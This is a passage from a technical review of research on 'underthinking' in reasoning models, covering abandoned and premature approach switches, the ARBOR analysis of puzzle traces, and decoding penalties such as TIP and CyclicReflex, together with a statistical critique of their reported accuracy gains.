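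The experiment does test the effect of the branch's text. A rejected approach stays in the model's input with the rest of the trace, whether the switch was justified or premature.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, studied a similar effect without relying on edited failures. They gave 11 models the same questions with and without a wrong solution in the prompt, and asked the models to check any solution they were given before writing their own. On competition mathematics, the wrong solution usually lowered open-weight models' accuracy by about 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten problems from AIME 2024, GPT-oss 20B dropped from 51.9% to 17.5%. The strongest proprietary models were affected much less. On the same ten problems, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%.

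Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In the 24 Game, where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of the arithmetic, new answers remained closer to the rejected solution than answers written without it in the prompt. A model might therefore say it is dropping an approach but still reuse parts of it. Cheng and colleagues tested complete wrong solutions placed in the prompt. These differ from half-finished attempts in a model's own trace, which they left for future work.

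Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted thoughts directly into the reasoning traces of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. When the inserted thoughts addressed the right question but led to a wrong answer, accuracy fell well below what the models achieved without them. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong thought improved accuracy substantially, though not to its original level. In this experiment, a phrase prompting a change of approach helped the models recover from a bad one.

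Deleting all record of a failed branch, however, may lead a model to repeat the same mistake, as Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Search, Fail, Recover*. They trained small models to return to an earlier step after reaching a dead end in puzzles and planning tasks. To prevent repeated mistakes, their system leaves a short note summarizing the branch and why it failed. The summary column in Feng and colleagues' results suggests that such notes needn't do much harm.

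The evidence that premature switches in particular do harm is weaker. Li and colleagues found that abandoning a viable approach was barely associated with wrong answers on puzzles where software can check whether an approach was viable.

### Too much branching and too little

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, found that wrong answers can come from traces with too few branches as well as too many. This suggests that abandoned branches are not purely harmful, and that following one approach from start to finish is not always best.

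The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to turn each trace into a tree. DeepSeek-V3 first summarised the main steps of the solution, then matched each thought to one or more of them. It also labelled each thought as continuing the previous one, exploring an alternative, backtracking or checking a result. When a thought returned to an earlier step, the tree gained a new branch there.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a graph neural network, a model that can take a tree as input, to predict whether the answer was right. They tested five reasoning models on mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so random guessing would score 50%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, predictions based on the tree were correct 75.4% of the time on average, compared with 69.8% for predictions based on length alone. The difference was largest on general knowledge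 questions (72.4% compared with 60.0%) and almost zero on programming (82.2% compared with 81.6%).

To see what the predictions depended on, they identified the parts of each tree that influenced the network most, and examined 100 wrong responses from three of the tasks. Four patterns emerged:

- **Over-branching:** the trace makes many explorations or checks from a single point.
- **Step redundancy:** the trace produces too many thoughts about one step.
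- **Direct reasoning:** the trace follows a nearly straight path to a much later step.
- **Skipped thinking:** the trace jumps over several steps without working through them.

The last two involve too little exploration. A model that follows a single approach to a wrong answer may need to reconsider it, and discouraging switching would not help.

These patterns don't establish what causes wrong answers either. Jiang and colleagues did not compare traces question by question, so question difficulty could affect both the shape of the tree and the chance of an error. They counted the four patterns only in wrong responses, so it is unknown how often correct responses contain them. They also found well-structured traces that failed because of a calculation error or a misread question, and correct answers that came from guessing or trying every possibility.

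### Small omissions on deep problems

The case for persistence is stronger when a problem needs many correct decisions in a row. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) illustrates this with a simple mathematical model. A search moves through a tree in which every decision has two branches, and $m$ of the endpoints are solutions. A systematic search eventually visits every endpoint, while a "wandering" search sometimes skips a branch and never returns to it.

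Let $p$ be the probability of skipping the branch that leads to a given solution at any one decision, and let $q = 1 - p$. If the decisions are independent, the probability of keeping the necessary branch $k$ times in a row is $q^k$. The search therefore misses that solution with probability $1 - q^k$. If the solutions are independent too, it misses all $m$ of them with probability $(1 - q^k)^m$. Lu and colleagues set $k$ to $d - 1$, where $d$ is the depth of the tree, which gives a success rate of

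$$p_s = 1 - \left(1 - q^{d-1}\right)^m$$

Suppose the search has a 5% chance of skipping the necessary branch at each decision, and the tree has five solutions. The success rate is 99% at a depth of 11, 89% at 21 and 33% at 51. With only one solution, the rates are 60%, 36% and 8%. A model with this weakness could look almost perfect on short problems that have several solutions, then fail on longer ones, even though its chance of skipping a branch at each decision stays the same.

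The formula simplifies the search in several ways. Lu and colleagues describe a tree with $2^d$ endpoints, which requires $d$ decisions, so the exponent should arguably be $d$. That would lower the rates slightly. When solutions share early branches, one omission loses several solutions at once, and the true success rate is lower than the formula suggests. On the other hand, a real trace can return to an approach it dropped.

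The wandering model also assumes that exploring a bad branch does no harm and that the search has time to visit everything. Feng and colleagues propose nearly the opposite explanation, that abandoned text damages the reasoning that follows. In the wandering model, the search fails because it never visits the right branch, and premature switching would contribute if the trace never came back to the viable approach.

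Lu and colleagues looked for this kind of decline by asking six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. As the number of orderings grew, all six models found a smaller share of them, and the smaller models declined faster. Skipped branches would produce this pattern, but so would calculation errors, repeated work and stopping too soon, all of which Lu and colleagues observed in the traces. They also saw models abandon promising approaches halfway, but did not measure how often because they found this too hard to define and detect reliably.

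## What happens after a model drops a reachable subgoal?

On puzzles, dropping an approach or subgoal that could still have worked often leads to a long detour but is only weakly associated with a wrong answer. Li and colleagues found this by applying ARBOR, their software for tracking the state of a solution, to 11,718 Qwen3-8B traces on ZebraLogic, the 24 Game and PlanBench. Their study is the most direct evidence so far on premature switches, but expert readers confirmed only about a third of the abandonments ARBOR flagged.

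### How ARBOR follows a trace

In the first of ARBOR's three stages, a language model (Qwen3.8-27B) labels each step of the trace by what it does, such as deriving a result, assuming a case, checking something or ruling it out. A step is usually about a sentence long. The model processes a few steps at a time, and ARBOR keeps the majority label from five runs.

Next, an ordinary program uses the labels to build a tree in which each node is a state of the solution. A step can add, check, close or return to a node. When a 24 Game trace contains "3*8, 4*6, 12+12, etc.", the program adds three nodes. If the trace later repeats a calculation in the same context, the program returns to the existing node, even if the wording has changed.

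The last stage checks whether each node can still lead to a correct solution. On ZebraLogic, where each puzzle has only one solution, a case is viable only if it agrees with that solution.

One of the ZebraLogic traces contains a justified switch. While working out where Carol lives, the model assumes that she is in house 4, deduces that Bob must be in house 5, and drops the case because clue 5 rules out that placement for Bob. It then tries Carol in house 6, which again puts Bob in house 5. This time it checks a different clue and keeps the impossible placement until the trace ends. Li and colleagues call this mistake an infeasible derivation, a step that conflicts with the puzzle's constraints.

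A 24 Game trace with the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12 contains a premature switch. The model considers 12 × 2 and tries to make 2 from 1 and 7. It calculates that 7 − 1 is 6, briefly considers other uses of the 7, and then moves on with "Alternatively, maybe using 8 and 12 together." But 8 − 6 = 2, so one more subtraction would have produced the 2 it needed for a solution, 12 × (8 − (7 − 1)).

The model left out the 8 and tried to make 2 from only 1 and 7, which is impossible. ARBOR still counts the branch as viable because it tests whether the available numbers, including the 8, can complete 12 × 2. A reader who looked only at the model's attempt might reasonably call the branch a dead end.

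### Four ways to lose track of an approach

Four of ARBOR's categories are relevant here:

- **Branch abandonment:** the model leaves an approach that is still viable.
- **Subgoal abandonment:** the model sets a subgoal that it could still reach, then leaves it unfinished.
- **Subgoal churn:** the model sets the same subgoal again without having made progress on it.
- **False rejection:** the model checks a viable approach and wrongly rules it out.

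Li and colleagues count the two kinds of abandonment as underthinking. They classify churn as repetition and false rejection as an unsupported deduction, although a false rejection also makes the model leave a viable approach.

Models abandoned a branch in 47% of traces overall, with rates of 60% on the 24 Game, 44% on ZebraLogic and 38% on PlanBench. Subgoal abandonment was rarer, at 31% on the 24 Game and 4% on PlanBench. Under ARBOR's scheme, ZebraLogic traces contain no subgoals, so the evidence on subgoals comes mostly from one arithmetic task, the 24 Game.

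Churn can involve an unreachable subgoal. In one trace, the model planned to make 24 from 8, 8, 8 and 11 as 8 × 3, which required making 3 from 8, 8 and 11. No combination of those three numbers makes 3, but the model returned to the same plan 64 steps later. The puzzle has a different solution, 8 × 11 − 8 × 8. Here the model would have done better to rule out the subgoal permanently.

### How long is the detour?

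Li and colleagues measured how many tokens each abandonment used by counting from when the model left the branch until it returned, or to the end of the trace if it never did. They did the same for false rejections. For churn, they counted only the tokens in the burst of repeated steps.

The median detour after subgoal abandonment was 1,489 tokens, or 46.7% of the trace. For branch abandonment, the medians were 906 tokens and 20.8%. For subgoal churn, the median was only 15 tokens.

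The table gives the median detour as a share of the trace, together with how often the model returned.

| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch abandonment, detour | 22.8% | 12.5% | 37.6% |
| Branch abandonment, returned | 42.9% | 70.7% | 22.0% |
| Subgoal abandonment, detour | – | 47.8% | 39.8% |
| False rejection, detour | 34.7% | 45.4% | 37.1% |
| False rejection, returned | 21% | 18% | 1.5% |

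These are medians per event, and most traces contain no such event, so the 46.7% doesn't mean that subgoal abandonment uses nearly half of all tokens. The detour also includes useful work, such as the successful solution when the model drops one approach and solves the puzzle with the next.

The median of 46.7% for subgoals depends heavily on where in the trace the model abandons them. Across the 24 Game and PlanBench, the model resumed an abandoned subgoal in only 6% of cases, so the count nearly always runs to the end of the trace. A random point in a trace has, on average, half the trace after it, so subgoals abandoned at random points would give a median close to 46.7%, whether or not abandoning them made the trace longer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on position and doesn't establish what caused the later text.

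The branch figures are more informative because the model returned more often. The detour was shortest on the 24 Game, where returns were most common, and longest on PlanBench, where they were rarest.

### Returning and leaving without a verdict

On the 24 Game, the model went back to about seven in ten abandoned branches, and four in five of those returns began with a new derivation. But the model usually recovered by finding another route, and the solution it eventually found was in the abandoned branch in only 6.9% of cases.

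Qwen3-8B rarely said whether an approach could work when abandoning it. On the 24 Game, it explicitly ruled out the approach at that point in 9.5% of abandonments. A second record of the same events gives 11.2%, and Li and colleagues are still reconciling the two figures. In more than 80% of abandonments on both the 24 Game and ZebraLogic, the model never ruled out the approach.

The model may still write "alternatively" when it leaves, as in the example with 12 × 2, but it doesn't say that the old approach has failed. The definitions partly explain the low figure, since a trace that wrongly says a viable approach has failed can count as false rejection instead. ARBOR doesn't record whether branches are open or closed on PlanBench, so there is no comparable figure.

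On every task, the model returned to branches it had wrongly rejected much less often than to branches it had merely abandoned. An incorrect verdict stays in the trace and may discourage the model from looking again, but the difference could also arise because the model wrongly rejects and abandons branches in different situations.

Departures on the 24 Game tended to come early in an approach. The abandoned node was typically 5 steps old, compared with 17 steps at points where the model could have abandoned a viable branch but didn't. It also typically had no verdict and nothing built on it yet. A classifier given the state of the tree ranked a real departure above a comparable non-departure about 91% of the time, compared with 81% when given only the step labels and position in the trace.

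### Are the answers more often wrong?

Li and colleagues used an odds ratio to measure how strongly abandoned subgoals are associated with wrong answers. The odds of a wrong answer are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. The ratio is the odds in traces with an abandoned subgoal divided by the odds in traces without one, so a ratio of 1 means no association. If 40% of traces without an abandoned subgoal were wrong, a ratio of 1.24 would mean about 45% of traces with one were wrong, and a ratio of 1.07 would mean about 42%.

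The first column of results below compares traces of equal length on the same type of puzzle. The second compares traces of the same problem, using up to 785 problems that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Event | Same type of puzzle | Same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal abandonment | 1.24 (1.03–1.46) | 1.18 (0.89–1.56) |
| Branch abandonment | 1.07 (0.95–1.20) | 0.83 (0.69–1.02) |
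| Subgoal churn | 1.28 (1.12–1.51) | 1.24 (0.98–1.57) |
| False rejection | 0.87 (0.76–0.99) | 1.03 (0.84–1.27) |
| Infeasible derivation | 2.90 (2.35–3.60) | 4.57 (3.22–7.03) |

The association for subgoal abandonment is weak. It is statistically significant when Li and colleagues pool the puzzles, but not on the 24 Game or PlanBench separately, or within the same problem.

Overall, branch abandonment has no significant association with correctness, but the results differ by benchmark. Traces with an abandoned branch were significantly more often right than those without one on the 24 Game, and significantly more often wrong on PlanBench.

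Infeasible derivations are much more strongly associated with errors. On the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on one, compared with 1% of right answers. For Qwen3-8B on these puzzles, failing to notice a false step looks like a bigger problem than abandoning a good approach.

Abandonment could still be harmful even when the ratio is near 1, because the comparison group includes traces that never found a viable approach. A model can abandon a viable approach only after finding one, and finding one should improve its chances.

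This problem is extreme for what Li and colleagues call post-answer attempts, in which the model leaves a complete, correct solution to try something else. These attempts have an odds ratio of 0.08, since most models that have found a correct solution go on to give it. But they can still do harm. Among failing 24 Game traces that had contained a correct solution, 54% ended with a wrong answer and 34% ran out of tokens. Post-answer attempts also help lower the odds ratio for underthinking as a whole to 0.57, so that figure is not evidence that underthinking improves accuracy.

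### Switch words are a poor guide

ARBOR can also test whether switch words identify premature switches. In Qwen3-8B's traces, half of the steps flagged by these words left a branch that could not lead to a correct solution. The share was 58% on ZebraLogic, 51% on PlanBench and 47% on the 24 Game. A count of switch words therefore includes many justified switches.

Switch words also appeared in only a quarter of all abandonment steps, and only 3.3% of steps with a switch word coincided with a branch or subgoal abandonment. These figures may understate the words' value as a warning, because a word can come before the recorded abandonment. In the 12 × 2 example, "alternatively" comes at step 16, but ARBOR records the abandonment at step 17, when the model makes its first calculation on the new approach.

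Many such words don't signal a change of approach. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) grouped the phrases that open passages of reasoning in traces from 12 models, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge a sample from GPQA Diamond. Of 1,294 passages with openings such as "wait", 85.4% rechecked a single calculation or claim, and only 1.6% abandoned the current strategy. The share that abandoned the strategy was also 1.6% among 192 passages with openings such as "alternatively perhaps". These are one model's judgements, but the gap between rechecking and abandonment is large.

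Words like "wait" and "but" don't reliably show whether a model is still changing its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared sentence openings before and after the point where a model settles on its answer. In three open-weight models, both words were among the most frequent markers before and after that point.

### How reliable are ARBOR's flags?

Li and colleagues asked four researchers in natural language processing to read flagged steps in context. For branch and subgoal abandonment, the readers had to decide whether the model had left an attempt that was still workable. They confirmed 14 of the 44 ARBOR flags on which they reached a decision, or 32%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. They confirmed 27% of the steps flagged by switch words, and the difference is too small to show that ARBOR's flags are more precise. For post-answer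 attempts, which are easier to recognise, they confirmed 77% of the flags.

Some of the disagreement may come from the readers, who had to judge from the text whether an approach could work, while ARBOR calculates it. The readers were initially undecided on 11 abandonment cases, some flagged by ARBOR and some by switch words. After seeing ARBOR's result for whether the branch was viable, they decided nine of the cases and agreed with ARBOR in seven. This follow-up didn't cover the flags they had already rejected, so it doesn't show how many of those were correct.

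If most of the flags are wrong, the odds ratios are hard to interpret, because mixing real abandonments with ordinary steps would tend to pull the ratio towards 1 even if real abandonments did considerable harm. Labelling mistakes would tend to have the same effect. The labelling model matched the reference labels on 89% of steps for PlanBench, 94% for ZebraLogic and 95% for the 24 Game, ignoring differences that don't affect the tree. The reference traces averaged about 390 steps, so a typical trace could contain 20 to 40 mislabelled steps. Li and colleagues also used these traces to develop the system, so accuracy on new traces may be lower.

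The detailed estimates of harms and odds come from Qwen3-8B alone. In a smaller comparison on matched problems, branch abandonment was about as frequent in the 1.7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Subgoal abandonment was less frequent in the smallest model than in the 8-billion-parameter one, and about equally frequent in the two larger models. All three models belong to the same family, and Li and colleagues tuned the labelling to its style of reasoning.

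### Why the original claim could still hold elsewhere

Wang and colleagues originally claimed that underthinking lowers accuracy, largely because they found many more switches in wrong responses to hard exam problems than in correct ones. Li and colleagues also looked for abandonment in correct responses and found that it was common. Qwen3-8B answered 78% of 24 Game samples correctly, and 60% of its traces contained an abandoned branch. Even if every unsuccessful trace had one, nearly half of the successful traces must have had one too. Researchers who search only wrong responses for dropped approaches can't measure how often models recover from dropping them.

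Problem difficulty may also explain part of the original correlation. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counted switch words in newer open-weight models and found that they are still more frequent on harder problems. From the easiest level to the hardest, the rate rose from 1.45 to 3.41 switches per thousand tokens for Kimi K2.6 and from 1.16 to 1.81 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

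The type of task could explain some of the remaining difference. A 24 Game trace typically tries many short alternatives, switching about every seven steps. Many puzzles have several solutions, so losing one route may matter little. A PlanBench trace builds a single long chain of actions, and the model rarely returned to abandoned branches and was more often wrong after leaving one. Hard mathematics may be closer to PlanBench, with long arguments and few workable routes. That would fit the original claim, but ARBOR can't test it on hard mathematics.

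Li and colleagues compared traces of equal length, whereas Wang and colleagues found that wrong responses were much longer than right ones. If abandoning a viable approach makes the trace longer, and a longer trace gives the model more chances to make a mistake, then holding length constant removes this part of the harm from the odds ratio.

A detour can also cause a failure by using up the model's remaining tokens. Qwen3-8B was limited to 8,192 tokens on ZebraLogic and the 24 Game, and 16,000 on PlanBench. On ZebraLogic, 27% of its traces hit the limit before giving an answer, and these account for nearly all its failures there. The odds ratios for wrong answers exclude these traces. The median detour after an abandoned ZebraLogic branch was 948 tokens, more than a tenth of the limit, so a model near the limit might run out of tokens before returning to a workable approach.

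So far, though, the puzzle data don't show this. Across the three tasks, branch abandonment was less common in traces that ran out of tokens than in those that finished, with an odds ratio of 0.64. The traces that ran out also spent a larger share of their tokens on approaches that could no longer succeed. On ZebraLogic, that share was 58%, compared with 25% in traces that finished. Many of the traces that ran out might have finished if the model had given up on those approaches sooner.

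## How does a decoding penalty on switching work, and what does it gain?

The best-known remedy for underthinking is the thought switching penalty (TIP), which makes a model less likely to leave an approach soon after starting it. Wang and colleagues proposed it in the study that named the problem. TIP lowers the logits of words such as "alternatively" during decoding, so it needs no training. On AIME 2024, it raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy by almost six percentage points but DeepSeek-R1's by only one. When three other groups retested TIP or a close variant on the same exam, the gains averaged about one point.

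### The rule

TIP has three ingredients: a set $\hat V$ of tokens that tend to open a new thought, a strength $\alpha$ and a duration $\beta$. For the first $\beta$ tokens of each thought, the decoding program subtracts $\alpha$ from the logit of every token in the set:

$$z'_{t,v} = z_{t,v} - \alpha\, m_{t,v}$$

Here $z_{t,v}$ is the original logit of token $v$ at position $t$, and $z'_{t,v}$ is the logit after the penalty. The factor $m_{t,v}$ is 1 if $v$ belongs to $\hat V$ and $t$ is less than $\Psi + \beta$, where $\Psi$ is the position where the current thought began. Otherwise it is 0, and the logit stays the same. Softmax then turns the logits $z'_{t,v}$ into probabilities as usual. Setting either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to zero gives ordinary decoding.

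When a new thought begins, $\Psi$ moves to the thought's first token and the penalty restarts. With $\beta = 600$, the penalty covers all of a trace made up of 150-token thoughts, but only the first 600 tokens of a 2,000-token thought.

If the switch words together have probability $p$, the penalty changes this to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\alpha}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 3$, the penalty lowers a switch word's chance from 30% to about 2%. The chance returns to normal once the thought is 600 tokens long. The effect builds up over a thought. If a switch word would normally have a 30% chance at each of six points in the first 600 tokens, the model gets past all six without switching about 12% of the time under ordinary decoding and 88% of the time with the penalty.

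A penalty of $\alpha = 3$ still lets the model switch when switching is very likely, since it lowers a penalised word's chance only from 99% to 83%. A penalty of $\alpha = 20$ would effectively ban the same word by lowering its chance to about one in five million.

Temperature also affects the penalty's strength. If the program subtracts the penalty before dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.6, a common setting for these models, then $\alpha = 3$ has the same effect as subtracting 5 after the division, and the word's 30% chance falls to 0.3%. Two studies can therefore use the same $\alpha$ but apply penalties of quite different strength.

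### Choosing the strength and duration

Wang and colleagues tuned TIP with QwQ-32B-Preview on the 60 problems of AIME 2022 and 2023 and kept AIME 2024 for testing. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent at 20 of the settings they tried.

| Strength $\alpha$ | $\beta = 300$ | $\beta = 400$ | $\beta = 500$ | $\beta = 600$ | $\beta = 700$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.2 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 39.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
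| 5 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 38.3 |
| 10 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 39.1 | 38.0 | 39.0 | 38.4 |
| 20 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 |

They chose $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$, which gave the highest accuracy. They interpret the results to mean that a weak penalty works better when it lasts longer, and that a strong one does harm if it lasts too long.

The results are too uneven to support that reading much. At $\alpha = 3$, the score rises 4.1 points from 300 to 400 tokens, then falls 0.8 by 500, rises 1.3 by 600 and falls 2.7 by 700. This row contains both the best and the worst results in the table, and has the lowest average of the four rows. The row for $\alpha = 20$ has the highest average and varies by only 1.4 points.

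So the chosen setting may have ranked first partly by luck. The highest of 20 noisy scores usually overstates how good that setting is, so the result on a separate exam is better evidence. Surprisingly, a near-total ban on switch words did about as well as a mild penalty. Perhaps these words are seldom necessary in the first few hundred tokens of a thought by QwQ-32B-Preview, or perhaps the model changes course in other ways.

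### The published gains

In the first version of their study, Wang and colleagues tested the penalty only on QwQ-32B-Preview, because DeepSeek's interface for R1 didn't let users change the logits. With four responses per problem, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.8% on AIME 2024, from 57.1% to 59.3% on GPQA Diamond, and from 82.8% to 84.3% on the hardest level of MATH-500.

A later evaluation used 32 responses per problem and added DeepSeek-R1. With the switching penalty, QwQ-32B-Preview rose from 38.3% to 44.1% on AIME 2024, and R1 from 73.8% to 74.8%. The gains on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 were again smaller than QwQ's gain on AIME.

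Each model gave 32 responses to each of 30 problems, or 960 in total. QwQ gained about 56 correct answers (6 percentage points) and R1 about 10 (1 point). At the 95% level, random variation between samples could shift the difference by up to about 4.4 points for QwQ and 3.9 for R1. QwQ therefore probably did improve on these 30 problems, while R1's gain could easily be chance.

Sampling more responses per problem doesn't make up for having only 30 problems. A gain of 5.8 points equals about 1.7 problems, so it could come entirely from two problems that went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. If the effect of TIP varies across problems with a standard deviation of 15 points (a plausible assumption), the margin of error for a new set of similar problems is about 5.4 points, almost as large as the gain.

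Without TIP, QwQ-32B-Preview's score on AIME 2024 also varied considerably, from 46.7% with one response per problem to 41.7% with four and 38.3% with 32. This range is larger than any gain from TIP, so comparisons on this exam that use only a few responses per problem are weak evidence.

### Do fewer switches explain the gains?

With TIP, R1's switch words fell by 59% on AIME 2024 and its score rose by one point, while QwQ's switch words fell by only 14% and its score rose by nearly six. If TIP works by preventing premature switches, one might have expected R1 to gain more.

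Without TIP, R1 got 26% of its responses wrong and QwQ got 62% wrong, so R1 had less room to improve. This accounts for only part of the gap between their gains, since TIP also removed a larger share of QwQ's wrong answers, about 9% compared with 4% of R1's.

The explanation could still be right. QwQ may drop more viable approaches than R1 does, so that preventing a switch helps it more on average. The list of switch words came from QwQ's responses, and R1 may have kept switching with other words. R1's true gain could also be a few points larger than the measured one. But two models are too few to rule out that TIP helped QwQ in some way that has little to do with viable approaches.

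QwQ's switch words fell by only a seventh, which is surprising because the penalty makes a word with a 30% chance about 14 times less likely inside its window. Most of the switch words must have come late in a thought or at points where the model was almost certain to write them, or else TIP mainly postponed them until the window closed. If TIP postponed them, it gave each approach a few hundred more tokens without changing how many approaches the model tried. That might be enough to help if approaches often fail because they stop one step short.

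The underthinking score is of little help in deciding this. In the four-sample results, QwQ's score on AIME 2024 fell from 72.4 to 68.2 with TIP. Even then, about two-thirds of a typical wrong response came after the first thought the judges accepted. Because the judges accept many bad thoughts, the score may be a poor measure of whether the model was finishing viable approaches.

Researchers could run a more informative control by applying the same penalty at the start of each thought to words unrelated to switching, such as "therefore". If accuracy rose by as much, preventing switches would not explain the gain.

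### What other researchers found

TIP has become a standard baseline, so most of the later evidence on it comes from researchers who are proposing a rival method and have no particular reason to tune TIP well.

Zhang and colleagues tested TIP on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 32 responses per AIME 2024 problem. They also tried adding the instruction "Explore each idea thoroughly before moving on" to the usual request to think step by step. Accuracy was 28.9% with ordinary decoding, 29.0% with the added instruction, and 31.3% with TIP. An instruction at the top of the trace seems to do little for a model this small.

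Peng and colleagues tested four models with eight responses per AIME problem and a limit of 14,336 tokens. *CyclicReflex* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three distilled models. The table gives all the AIME 2024 results in percent.

| Source | Model | Ordinary | TIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3 | 44.1 | +5.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 | 74.8 | +1.0 |
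| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 31.3 | +2.4 |
| Peng and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5 | 30.4 | +2.9 |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 58.3 | −3.8 |
| Peng and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4 | 62.5 | +2.1 |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | 67.5 | +0.4 |
| Fan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Fan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43 | 43 | 0 |
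| Fan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 42 | 47 | +5 |

The eight retests show an average gain of 1.1 points, and no single retest's gain is distinguishable from chance. No later group in the table repeated the test on QwQ-32B-Preview, the model with the largest gain and the one TIP was tuned for. The original result may therefore be correct for that model but a poor predictor of gains on others.

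The rest of the comparison by Peng and colleagues is similar. Averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500, grade-school word problems and a programming test, TIP's gains ranged from 0.05 points for Qwen3-32B to 1.75 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's gain came entirely from the programming test, where its score rose from 71.8% to 81.1%, and its average on the other three tests fell slightly. Two other decoding methods also tested gained 8.5 and 11.6 points on the programming test, so the ordinary run may have been unusually poor.

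TIP also changed the average response length by only −1.3% to +0.8%. If it were removing many useless detours, the traces should have become noticeably shorter. On three question sets outside mathematics and programming, covering mysteries and other story puzzles, common sense, and medicine, it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 0.6 points and raised Qwen3-8B's by 0.5.

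Fan and colleagues tested a somewhat different rule. As they write it, the penalty covers a single stretch at the start of the trace and doesn't restart with each thought. It also applies to "wait" and "but", which often introduce a check rather than a new approach. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) likewise describes TIP as suppressing "wait". Results for this broader penalty aren't straightforward replications.

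Across four sets of mathematics problems and three models, the version of the penalty that Fan and colleagues tested improved six of the twelve scores, left four unchanged and lowered two, both on AIME 2025. The average change was one point. The penalty also reduced two models' accuracy on a programming test.

They report that TIP helps on hard problems and hurts on easier ones. They sorted one model's MATH-500 responses into three groups by length and by the number of words such as "wait". With ordinary decoding, the model's accuracy in these groups was 92%, 71% and 21%. TIP raised accuracy in the last group and lowered it in the other two.

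Part of this pattern would probably appear without any penalty, for the same reason that retrying failed traces guarantees some improvement. Some responses in the "hard" group were long and hesitant because of bad luck, so a second ordinary run would likely do better on those problems and a little worse on those where the first run went smoothly.

### When the model gets several tries

Many systems generate several responses and choose an answer by majority vote or by taking the shortest response. Taking the shortest works because wrong responses tend to be longer. Raising the accuracy of individual responses doesn't automatically make either method more accurate.

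With enough responses, TIP improves a majority vote only on problems where it lifts the right answer past the most common wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time, the vote already finds the right answer, so raising the 40% to 50% adds nothing. Raising the right answer from 10% to 20% doesn't help either if a wrong answer still comes up 30% of the time. TIP helps the shortest-response method only if it makes right responses shorter relative to wrong ones, and we can't tell that from the average lengths Peng and colleagues report.

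Fan and colleagues measured how often at least one of $N$ responses to a MATH-500 problem was right, for $N$ up to 16. TIP's advantage shrank as $N$ grew. They suggest that suppressing words that signal a switch makes the responses less varied, which is a drawback when the point of drawing 16 responses is to try different things. However, any advantage would tend to shrink here, because with 16 tries a model solves most MATH-500 problems anyway.

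### Raising the odds of a switch as well

TIP can only push in one direction. The method Fan and colleagues propose, CyclicReflex, alternately raises and lowers the logits of words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" in a triangular wave. It adds to each of these logits the amount

$$\delta(t) = A\left|\,4 \cdot \frac{(t - C/4) \bmod C}{C} - 2\,\right| - A$$

where $A$ is the height of the wave and $C$ is its period in tokens. The adjustment starts at zero, reaches $+A$ a quarter of the way through each cycle, returns to zero at the halfway point and falls to $-A$ at three quarters. With $A = 3$, chosen here only for illustration, a word with a 2% chance would rise to 29% at the top of the wave, and a word with a 30% chance would fall to 2% at the bottom.

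The idea comes from neural network training, where alternating between large and small adjustments can work better than keeping them the same size. Fan and colleagues argue that a model settles on a bad answer if it uses too few of these words, and doesn't settle on any answer if it uses too many.

CyclicReflex beat ordinary decoding in all twelve of the paper's mathematics comparisons, by 2 to 11 points, with traces of about the same length. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the distilled Llama model went from 42% to 53%. The consistency of the gains is more impressive than any single figure. But every AIME score the paper gives for TIP and CyclicReflex matches a whole number of problems out of 30, as a single run would produce, so chance could account for several points of each gain.

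If these gains hold up, they cast some doubt on the idea behind TIP. A rule that encourages switching half the time outperformed one that only discourages it, so the timing of switches may matter more than their total number. But the wave depends only on the token count, so it will encourage a switch in the middle of a good derivation if the cycle is at its peak.

### What a penalty on words can't detect

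TIP penalizes only the words on its list, so a model can still switch approaches without using them. Peng and colleagues describe a problem about regular polygons in which the model got stuck on angles and arcs, then wrote "Let me think about the coordinates..." and began a different approach. A penalty on "alternatively" would not have prevented that switch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method, which also relies on such words to find switches.

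The penalty may even encourage switches that don't use the listed words. Probability taken from those words goes to all other tokens in proportion, including any that can also start a new approach. If the penalty cuts a switch word's probability from 30% to 2%, every unlisted token becomes about 1.4 times as likely. The count of switch words can therefore fall by more than switching itself, which is one reason to be careful with R1's 59%.

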